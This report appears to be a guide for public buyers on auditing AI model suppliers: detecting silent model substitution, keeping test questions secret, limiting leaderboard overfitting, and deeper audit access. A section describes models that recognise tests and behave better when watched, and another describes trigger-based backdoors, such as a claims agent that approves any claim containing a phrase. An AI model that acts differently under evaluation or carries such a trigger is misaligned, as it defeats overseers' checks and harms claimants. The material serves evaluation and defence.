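Suppliers have good reasons to want the freedom to update. Chauvin and colleagues list safety, cost and infrastructure among the reasons systems change. The benefits agency also needs the rule store updated whenever the rules change. If the assistant starts disclosing claimants' payments, the supplier should fix it that day, without waiting for two caseworkers to spend 209 hours marking a 628-case test. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew a suspect change from one model even though it could not reproduce the fault there, and a duty to retest first would have delayed the withdrawal. The supplier may also have no choice, because the developer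 can change or retire the underlying model. The agency needs to find out when something has changed, either because the contract requires an announcement or through its own checks.

### Why an ordinary test misses partial rerouting

Suppose the assistant normally answers 90 percent of questions correctly. The supplier then starts sending a tenth of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model that is right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to:

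0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88

Over 100,000 conversations a year, that means 2,000 more wrong answers. The agency reruns its test with 500 questions, accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The agency should therefore raise the alarm only at 438 right answers or fewer, which is more than 1.645 × 1.34 = 2.2 points below 90 percent.

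The rerouted service averages 440 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 7.3. The alarm line is slightly below that average, so the agency misses the rerouting 59 percent of the time, according to an exact binomial calculation. If the 90 percent figure came from a single earlier test of 500 questions, the baseline is uncertain too, and the agency misses the change more than 70 percent of the time.

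Asking more questions helps, and so does choosing better ones. Suppose the agency finds questions that the full model answers correctly 95 percent of the time and the cheap one only 20 percent. If a tenth of requests are rerouted to the cheap one, accuracy on those questions falls from 95 to 87.5 percent, a drop of 7.5 points instead of two.

| Check | False alarms | Rerouting caught |
|---|---|---|
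| 500 ordinary questions, once | 5% | 41% |
| 500 new questions in each of three months, alarm if any month fails | 13% | 80% |
| The same three months, added together and judged once | 5% | 80% |
| 150 targeted questions, alarm at 13 or more errors | 4% | 94% |

Adding the months together is better than judging each separately because it catches as much with fewer false alarms, but it means waiting three months. The agency would need about 2,500 ordinary questions to match the 150 targeted ones.

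The agency can find targeted questions by testing a few cheap models and keeping the questions they get wrong. These questions work best when the substitute resembles those cheap models. They also have to look like normal enquiries, because a supplier that recognised them could send them all to the full model.

### Methods that compare a service with the advertised model

Auditors can also look for differences that have nothing to do with right and wrong answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the problem formally. Let *P*spec(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and *P*actual(*y*|*x*) the same probability for the service. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the two are equal for all the prompts that users send. If the provider uses the advertised model for only a share *p* of requests,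 then:

*P*actual = *p* × *P*spec + (1 − *p*) × *P*alt

*P*alt belongs to the substitute. As *p* approaches 1, the mixture becomes almost indistinguishable from the real thing.

Much of the study concerns quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, for instance in 8 bits each. The compressed model needs less memory and often runs faster.

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
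|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style | About 50 percent accuracy at telling original from compressed models, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Models named their family or developer but were unreliable about size and compression; a hidden instruction could change the answer |
| Compare samples of answers statistically ("model equality testing") | With a fifth of answers from the compressed version, it raised the alarm about 5 percent of the time, no more than for an honest provider |
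| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU and its compressed version 77.8 |
| Switch off randomness and look for identical text | Answers never matched exactly between providers and the researchers' own copies |
| Compare the probabilities behind each word | The strongest signal from software, but it needs a reference copy and a provider that reveals the probabilities |

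A provider can defeat several of these checks by recognising known test prompts or by mixing answers from two models. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and suggested secure hardware that can prove which model ran.

The failures matter less to some buyers than to others. If a compressed model does as well as the original on the agency's own questions, claimants may lose nothing, although the supplier has charged for a product it did not deliver. But Cai and colleagues warn that compression may affect safety, so an agency that suspects it should repeat its tests for serious errors as well as recheck the overall score.

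### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that sends each prompt to the service only once and uses messages that resemble everyday traffic. This makes it harder for a provider to spot. The auditor needs an authentic copy of the advertised model on its own computer, and proceeds as follows:

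1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations. Send each once to the service and 100 times to the authentic copy.
2. Score every answer by how predictable the authentic copy finds it. At each word, the copy ranks all possible next words by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
3. For each prompt, find where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If 30 of them have lower scores, its position is 0.30. A random draw settles ties.
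4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so the positions should be even. A different model will tend to give answers that the copy finds too surprising or too predictable, and the positions will bunch together. To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the *n* positions from lowest to highest and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

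*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *r*ᵢ is the *i*th lowest position, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would fall if the positions were evenly spread. The auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same if a value this large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

The researchers measured power, the chance of detecting a substitution, as the share of rerouted requests rose from none to all, and averaged it over that range. A test that could not detect substitutions would score about 0.05. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for model equality testing. Against 8-bit versions, it averaged only 0.05 to 0.13. Its highest scores, 0.86 to 0.90, were against hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards.

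An alarm needs interpretation because a small formatting difference can trigger it. Model equality testing flagged one commercial provider's Mistral model in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer, and once they restored it, the test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials. The rank test had flagged that service in only 19 percent of trials.

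Most buyers would struggle to get the authentic copy the test requires, because nobody outside the developer has one for a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude. Even with an open model, the agency would have to reproduce the supplier's instructions and rule store, or get access to the model without them. The researchers also did not try the test against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

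### Cheaper probes

Later methods don't need a local copy. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, studied relays, companies that pass customers' requests to other companies' models. In their method, an auditor asks a service to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model favours certain options, so its picks form a recognisable pattern. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the picks with a stored pattern from the developer's official service.

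An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. Miao and colleagues tested the audit by substituting each of 16 models for every other. For the four advertised models that they analysed by cost, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. In simulations, they also estimated the share of requests that had been rerouted. When half were rerouted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three points with 1,000.

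The method also raises alarms when the model has not changed. Asking DeepSeek Flash for a different answer style or format set off an alarm in at least 99 percent of trials, and larger changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions set one off every time. The agency's assistant has long instructions about benefits, so comparing it with the bare model would make it look like a different model. The agency would do better to record the assistant's own pattern on the day of the acceptance test and compare later results with that.

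Chauvin and colleagues check whether a service has changed by using prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the answer. Even with randomness turned down as far as possible, the model sometimes begins with one word and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The researchers find these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

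The researchers tested this method of detecting changes on nine small models that they had altered slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, checks with five prompts, asked three times each, scored 0.9. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at one OpenAI model's prices, while the best earlier black-box method would have cost $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on roughly three-quarters of the 131 commercial services they searched. An alarm doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse, so the agency would respond to one by rerunning its own test.

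### Unofficial resellers

The strongest evidence of substitution in the market comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to leading models in places where the developers do not offer it, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They audited three popular ones, testing eight models from each, 24 offerings in all. In 11 of the 24, a fingerprinting program matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version.

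The largest gap in performance appeared in a model whose fingerprint was correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam through the official service, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut the reasoning it does before it answers. A buyer that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

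A single benchmark can also miss a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The real GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B score almost the same on difficult science questions (44.6 and 42.9 percent) but differ widely on competition mathematics (14.4 and 3.3 percent).

A fingerprint match does not prove substitution. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly have scored so well, so those two matches may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also audited only three sellers and left out authorised channels such as the big cloud companies. An agency that buys through one of those channels has less reason to expect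 fraud. Paying an unofficial seller more offers no protection, since price did not predict how far accuracy fell.

### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen had to install software that recognised the emissions test, but a language model could learn to recognise tests from its training, because test questions often differ from real ones. Test writers spell correctly, supply every fact the answer needs and ask one thing at a time, which claimants seldom do.

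Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but that rate does not measure the harm. Suppose the benefits assistant suspects a test in 90 percent of test cases and 10 percent of real conversations. If it makes serious errors in 0.2 percent of cases when it is suspicious and in 1 percent when it is not, the two error rates are:

- In the test: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 percent.
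- In use: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 percent.

This assistant would pass the 628-case test about 74 percent of the time, although its error rate with claimants would be more than three times the rate measured in the test. But if suspecting a test made no difference to its answers, the two error rates would be the same however often it suspected one. A low count of written suspicions would not show that the rates match either, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without writing about them.

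The agency needs to know whether the assistant's behaviour changes. Comparing test answers with a random sample of real conversations would eventually show this, but caseworkers would have to mark about 1,800 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference above. The two sets might also differ in difficulty.

For a fairer comparison, the agency can give the assistant each case twice, once as a tidy test question and once in a claimant's words, with the facts spread over several messages sent through the public website. If the assistant does worse on the second version, it may have recognised the first as a test and behaved differently, or it may have difficulty with untidy questions. The agency doesn't have to determine which in order to decide whether to accept the assistant. The second score is the one to compare with the pass mark, because that version is closer to what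 claimants will get.

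## Keeping test questions secret and fresh

Sending test questions through the public website makes a test more realistic, but it puts the questions on the supplier's computers. The supplier can then write answers to them, or save them with other users' messages and later train on them without noticing. Either would contaminate the next run of the same test.

A held-out test uses cases the supplier has not seen. The agency collects the questions, has caseworkers agree on the answers, and keeps both from anyone building an assistant. Suppliers get a separate practice set with the same kinds of question. When a supplier has finished its changes, the agency runs the held-out test and reports the result. NIST's *ActEV Prize Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2018), the rules of a contest for software that recognises activities in video, required entrants to finish all training and tuning before running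 their systems on the test data. Entrants also had to promise that nobody would look through the test videos beforehand.

### Who can hold the test

The agency's own caseworkers know the benefit rules and can write questions that fit its claimants. But in a small agency, the same people often write the test and explain the rules to the supplier, and they may accidentally give questions away. Bidders may also suspect the agency of helping a supplier it already works with.

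A public body such as NIST has no product to sell and can spread the cost over many users, but it decides which tasks to cover. A paid evaluator can build a test to order. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI released DualChem in October 2026, a set of 600 held-out chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI (now CAISSI). Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in that argument, but the evidence on contamination supports it.

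*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators that keep some or all of their testing methods secret. One risk is that an evaluator may take money from the companies it tests, as when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning puzzles for AI systems, accepts donations from AI labs and says that they don't influence its testing or scores. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim when the questions are hidden, so a buyer should ask an evaluator who its donors and other customers are.

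Several benefits agencies could also share one test on the national rules and split its cost, but the questions would then reach more suppliers. If five agencies each test four different suppliers, the questions reach 20 suppliers, and one leak spoils the test for all five agencies.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers give NIST a data set that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival, as capacity allows.

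NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes tests that are open to any model that fits their software interface. The tests take place in what NIST calls a sequestered environment, which is meant to keep the test data out of any model's training. NIST protects both models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. Data providers learn how leading models do on their task, and model providers learn how their models compare with others. NIST publishes the scores with their margins of uncertainty and the names of the submitting organisations.

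NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, which all use images. Lower scores are better on all three. In mid-August 2026, soon after the evaluation period opened, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered only one system, an open model from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1".

| Task | Hidden cases | Example model's score (95 percent interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
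| Estimate whether an image from a quantum device shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, by giving each answer a probability of one third |
| Decide whether software has correctly identified variants in a stretch of human genome | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5, by tossing a coin |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1, by never reporting an event |

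The last column follows from NIST's scoring formulas, if the genome score is a plain average of the two error rates. On the first two tasks, the example model did worse than a system that ignored the images. These results show that NIST's testing software runs, but they don't help anyone choose between current products.

The benefits agency could avoid building a test harness by offering its questions to NIST as a data provider. It would have to wait, because NIST has yet to add tests of language tasks and is choosing early data providers by how easy and useful their tests would be to add. The agency also can't plan an acceptance date around when NIST might add its test. The published tests give a model a fixed prompt, so a similar test for benefits would measure the underlying model more than a supplier's assistant with its rule store. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on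 new data and tasks.

The road map and the programme's FAQ do not explain how NIST would test a model that runs only on its developer's computers. In an earlier contest on finding hidden backdoors in AI models, contestants packaged their software in a container, and NIST ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give NIST the weights of their leading models to enter them on those terms.

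### When the supplier's servers receive the questions

Testing a hosted system means sending the questions to its supplier, so a test may be secret only the first time it is used. Withholding the official answers may not prevent this, because the supplier can hire experts to write its own.

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of puzzles for this reason. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks, which carry some risk of leakage because they have been sent to commercial models' servers, and a separate private set for final scoring. Systems tested on the private set have no internet access, which excludes GPT and Claude, according to ARC Prize. The better-protected test therefore can't measure the products most buyers are considering. For the semi-private set, ARC Prize relies on agreements with developers and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because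 a narrowing gap can be a sign that the hidden tasks are leaking.

Scale AI includes a model on its SEAL leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the questions. It allows exceptions, for instance for a major launch where it thinks the risk of overfitting is low. Without exceptions, the rule would require new questions for each developer's next model.

Drawing each test from a large bank of questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agency writes 5,000 questions and picks 628 at random for each test, allowing two serious errors as before. The supplier keeps every question it receives and works out the right answers. A system with a 1 percent rate of serious errors then has a 5 percent chance of passing the first test, about 9 percent for the second and about 29 percent for the fifth. If the agency used each question only once, the same bank would supply seven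 tests, each with a 5 percent risk of passing such a system.

The agency has several ways to limit the damage. The costs below assume that writing and checking a question takes half an hour.

| Remedy | Cost to the agency | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use each question once | 314 staff hours for each 628-case test | The used questions, and their topics and style |
| Write the questions just before the test | The same hours, squeezed into a few weeks | The same, but with less time for a leak beforehand |
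| Generate questions from templates | Several hours per template, very little per question | The templates, whose patterns a supplier can learn |
| Forbid the supplier and developer to keep the questions | Negotiation, perhaps a higher price | All the questions, if either company breaks the promise or logs them by accident |
| Run the system offline on the agency's computers | Hardware, technical staff and fewer bidders | Very little, if the supplier's staff can't take logs away |

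The agency can most easily find fresh questions in the enquiries it receives, but those that claimants typed into the assistant are already on the supplier's servers. Letters and telephone calls are a safer source.

Templates suit rules that involve arithmetic, because a program can vary the claimant's hours, pay and household and calculate the correct answer each time. But with the similarity assumed earlier (*ρ* = 0.5), 630 questions from 63 templates provide only about as much information as 115 independent questions.

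A ban on keeping test questions takes little effort and is worth having, but it must bind every company that handles them, including the developer and any cloud host. The agency can't normally check whether they comply. Running the system offline does protect the questions, but it is practical mainly for models with downloadable weights, and the agency would still need to confirm that claimants get the same system. For most agencies, the sensible choice is to write new questions for each important decision and ban companies from keeping them.

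### What repeated scores give away

A supplier can also learn from scores without seeing any questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how this works in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of answers and get a score for each list. Suppose a test has 200 yes/no questions. An entrant submits 100 lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and gives each question the answer that most of the kept lists gave. The kept lists are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list will get about 65 percent right on this test but only about 50 percent on any other. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the inflation in the score grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*).

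A supplier that keeps every change that raises its hidden test score, and undoes every change that lowers it, is selecting partly for luck. ARC Prize warns entrants that repeatedly modifying a program using its evaluation score as feedback leaks information.

The damage depends on how much feedback the agency gives. Suppose an assistant fails the 628-case test with six serious errors. If the agency names the six questions, the supplier can correct those answers and pass a rerun, while the error rate for claimants hardly changes. If the agency reports only a fail, the supplier learns very little, because every result before a pass is the same. It might as well have chosen all its versions in advance, so three attempts on the same questions give a supplier of bad systems at most a 15 percent chance of passing, three times the 5 percent chance for a single attempt. Raising the number of questions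 from 628 to 773 brings that maximum back to 5 percent.

#### The Ladder

Some buyers want to give suppliers more guidance than a pass or a fail. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. Choose a step size, *η*, and begin with no published error rate.
2. When a new version arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden cases.
3. If this is lower than the last published rate by more than *η*, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. The first version always gets a published rate.
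4. Otherwise, repeat the last published rate.

Here is how it would work with a step of two percentage points, expressed as accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy on the hidden test | Accuracy needed for a new figure | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | Any | 84% |
| 2 | 85.1% | Above 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 86.9% | Above 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 86.2% | Above 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 88.4% | Above 88% | 88% |

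The supplier can't tell from this whether version 4 was better or worse than version 3, so it can't exploit small gains that are due to chance. It can get at most about 50 new figures, however many versions it submits, because each must be at least one step better than the last.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the gap between the Ladder's published error rate and the true error rate of the best version so far is very likely to be at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test questions. On an ordinary leaderboard the gap can grow as √(*k*/*n*), so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large, while the Ladder's limit barely increases. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

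A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, based on how much the new system's results differ from those of the previous best. If two versions of the assistant get different results on 40 of 628 questions, the new one must get about six more questions right than the old one to earn a new score. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, and the ranking barely changed, apart from a few swaps among the top ten. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does not distort rankings when entrants aren't gaming the leaderboard. In a simulation of the random-answer attack, scores became badly inflated on the ordinary leaderboard but not on the Ladder, which is evidence that the Ladder stops gaming.

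The Ladder's guarantee needs far more data than a benefits agency has. For 20 submissions and a five-point step, Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 30,000 cases for 95 percent certainty that the published score is within ten points of the truth. It covers the worst possible behaviour by the supplier, so the Ladder will usually be more accurate than the formula guarantees. The Ladder is also weaker against entrants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Bidders that rent the same developer's model and share their results would pose a similar problem.

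#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, go further and let a hidden set answer many questions about a system's performance. Their method, Thresholdout, compares the hidden set with one that the supplier can see. For the agency it would work like this:

1. Choose a threshold, *T*, such as four percentage points, and a budget, *B*, for the number of times the supplier may overfit. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
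2. For each version, calculate the score on the practice questions and on the hidden questions.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, with fresh noise added, report the practice score.
4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with some noise, reset the threshold with new noise and deduct one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose one version scores 91 percent on the practice test and 90 on the hidden test. The agency reports 91, and the supplier learns only that its practice score is about right. The next version scores 97 on the practice test but still 90 on the hidden test. The agency reports roughly 90 and reduces the budget by one. A supplier that doesn't overfit can therefore keep requesting scores for a long time.

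The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *β*, every answer to *m* queries is within *τ* of the truth until the supplier has overfitted *B* times. The hidden set must contain a number of cases on the order of:

(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))}

The number of queries, *m*, can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set because *m* appears only inside a logarithm. The number of times the supplier overfits has to grow more slowly than the square of the set's size.

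Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 practice and 10,000 hidden examples whose labels came from coin tosses, so no classifier could truly beat 50 percent. An analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63 percent on the hidden set. When the analyst could access the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate was valid. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

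The constants in the proof require even more hidden cases than the Ladder's. To get answers within ten points with 95 percent confidence, for 20 versions and a budget of two, the agency would need more than two million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their experiments. An agency with a few hundred questions can't rely on either guarantee, but it can still apply the principle by scoring rarely, reporting coarse results and making its final decision on questions it has not used before.

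### Fairness to bidders and outsiders

Suppliers have good reasons to dislike secret tests. A bidder that doesn't know whether the test covers disability payments can't decide what to build or what to charge. It also can't tell whether it lost because its assistant was worse or because the answer key was wrong. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were open to inspection, but few people could audit an agency's hidden test this way.

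Secrecy can also protect the tester from scrutiny. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. A buyer can keep the questions secret without hiding the rules of the test.

A published blueprint meets many of these objections. It lists the topics and their weights, the number of questions, the instructions, the scoring rule and how the agency decided the correct answers. NIST does much of this for AITE. In its specification for the quantum-dot test, NIST (2026) describes the images, the scoring formula and how four experts independently checked the labels.

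Outsiders can find possible mistakes in a test from its blueprint alone, and raise them with NIST, without seeing any of the images. In the public-safety test, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed event, which seems backwards for software meant to alert dispatchers to emergencies. With those weights, a single false alarm in 3,000 cases would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.069, so either it raised no false alarms or NIST used a different calculation.

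Suppliers can't tell from a blueprint whether the questions are clear, so they also need samples. Scale AI decided to publish only 50 problems from GSM1k, its set of 1,000 school mathematics problems. The benefits agency could publish 60 questions with model answers and the caseworkers' marks for a few good and bad replies. It should choose these questions the same way as the hidden ones, because an unusually easy sample would mislead bidders about the work involved.

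To treat bidders equally, the agency should give them all an anonymised selection of past enquiries, because the current supplier has already seen thousands of claimants' questions. It should also test every bidder on the same hidden questions, as close to the same time as possible. If two equally good assistants, each right 95 percent of the time, get different sets of 200 questions, their scores will differ by more than two percentage points about a third of the time. Testing one bidder weeks before another gives the questions time to spread, particularly when both use the same developer's model.

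To allow appeals, the agency can show a hosted supplier its failed answers and the official ones after the test. This gives away little more, because the supplier's servers already have the questions. The supplier could have two weeks to challenge the marking, and a benefits adviser from outside the agency could decide disputes. Any correction has to apply to every bidder's score. The agency should then retire the questions, even if the supplier is entitled to another attempt.

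After the award, the agency can retire the questions and publish them with the official answers and the results, once it has removed anything that could identify a claimant. Claimants' advisers can then look for errors and for groups the test left out, and the next round of bidders gets better practice material. Developers may train on the published questions, which does no harm if the agency never scores anyone on them again. Publication comes too late to help a bidder that lost because of a faulty question, so the agency should have an outside adviser check the hidden test before using it. It should also find out in advance whether public-records law could force it to release the questions early.

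## What outside testing cannot establish, and what other evidence can

Fresh, secret questions stop a supplier from preparing for the test. But the benefits agency still sees only how the assistant handled those questions, and some faults that would harm claimants may never appear in its answers.

### What a pass leaves open

A random sample will probably miss very rare inputs. Suppose one enquiry in 100,000 contains a mix of facts that makes the assistant reveal another claimant's payments. A 628-case test has about a 0.6 percent chance of including such an enquiry. The 299-case calculation and its longer versions also depend on future enquiries resembling the sample, but someone who wants a neighbour's records will not ask typical questions and will keep trying until an input works. Queries can reveal a failure, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of them can guarantee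 how a black-box system behaves unless the tester makes further assumptions.

A pass also doesn't show why the system passed. Suppose two assistants refuse every test question about a neighbour's payments. One refuses because the software around it blocks access to other people's files. The other has a filter that catches the word "neighbour", so a question about "the lady at number 12" would get through. From outside, the agency can't study the filter separately from the model. Asking the assistant for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match what produced their answers.

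Deliberate faults are the hardest to find. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an engineer could make a claims agent approve any claim that contains an odd phrase and handle all others normally. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible testing will find. It also proves that, with some training methods, even a full view of the weights and training data won't reveal the backdoor. The proof covers classifiers, not language models, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) disputes how widely such results apply.

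### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues conclude from these limits that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model, whose weights they could see, and then trying them on the closed models. An auditor who can train a model further can check whether its safeguards removed a harmful ability or only hid it. In several experiments, training on a small number of new examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

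Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. From outside, the auditor can only compare answers to many pairs of questions. With internal access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish the two kinds of user. If they don't, the model is unlikely to treat those users differently. Casper and colleagues concede that these techniques are imperfect and that researchers have thoroughly explained only networks that do simple tasks.

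*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats black-box access as the minimum, adds that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer security risks. It leaves open when an audit needs more access, so the two papers are compatible. How much access the benefits agency needs depends on the harm it fears. Testing the assistant with the agency's own questions is a good way to measure how often it misleads ordinary claimants. An AI agent that can pay out money gives someone a reason to plant or search for a rare fault, so deeper access is more useful in that case.

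### Correcting a closed system from outside

A buyer that finds a fault from outside may be unable to repair it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this with a public college in Ontario that buys software to predict which new students will not finish their programmes. Advisers then contact the students at risk. The college can't change the model, but it can adjust the model's scores using what it knows about students' groups and past results.

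The researchers had 168,550 records of first-semester students, covering 15 years. They couldn't experiment on the supplier's model, so they trained a stand-in of the same general type and treated it as closed. They applied six published methods for reducing unequal treatment and checked the results on 42,138 records they had set aside. Before these corrections, the model predicted success for 92 percent of international students and 76 percent of domestic ones. Among students who did not succeed, it had wrongly predicted success for 56 percent of the international students and 44 percent of the domestic ones, so no adviser would have contacted those students.

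| Correction | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| One new cut-off score for everyone (GetFair) | Small changes, with almost no effect on accuracy |
| Separate adjustment for each group (decoupled classifiers) | Changed 23 predictions for age, and none for gender or residency |
| Relabel borderline cases in favour of the smallest group (reject option) | Widened the gap between international and domestic students |
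| Reverse predictions that seem biased (modification with bias scores) | Nearly closed one gender gap, but missed 84 percent of struggling women, up from 56, and 73 percent of struggling men, up from 41 |
| Correct the smallest group using a second model (bias mitigation) | Changed 706 predictions for residency, all for international students, and missed 77 percent of those who struggled |
| Set cut-offs so that half of each group counts as successful (group-balanced conformal prediction) | Made the rates nearly equal, but flagged about half of all students, far more than advisers could see |

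McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the figures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

Two corrections widened the residency gap because the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. When the corrections instead favoured the group with the lowest predicted success rate, the reject option narrowed the gap from 16 to 9 points but missed 50 percent of struggling domestic students. The bias mitigation method had no effect.

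Closed procurement explains only part of this. The college could have spotted the misdirected corrections using predictions and results it already holds. Some fairness measures also conflict mathematically whenever groups succeed at different rates, even for someone with full access to the model. The study covers one college and doesn't compare its results with what full access would have achieved, but it shows that adjusting scores from outside can move errors from one group to another without improving the predictions. If the benefits assistant does worse for claimants who write in a second language, the agency can send more of them to caseworkers, but only the supplier or developer can remove the cause.

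### An independent auditor

An auditor the agency trusts can examine a model's internals on its behalf. The agency, supplier and developer first agree on what the auditor may examine and report. The auditor then works at the developer's offices, or through an interface that runs analyses without letting anyone copy the weights. The agency gets the findings, along with a description of the methods and the level of access so that it can interpret them.

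An audit provides expert judgement rather than proof. The agency has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, that the developer provided the right model and records, and that claimants will get the version that was audited. Large models can be audited because the weights stay where they are. The main expenses are skilled staff and the developer's time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Casper and colleagues cite as a precedent for on-site inspections, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

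Developers worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, and that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk because competitors regularly recruit them. But developers have little reason to give auditors access unless the law requires it, and a benefits agency can't compel a developer to do so when the agency's supplier only rents the model. The agency can ask for an existing audit report or join other agencies in requesting one.

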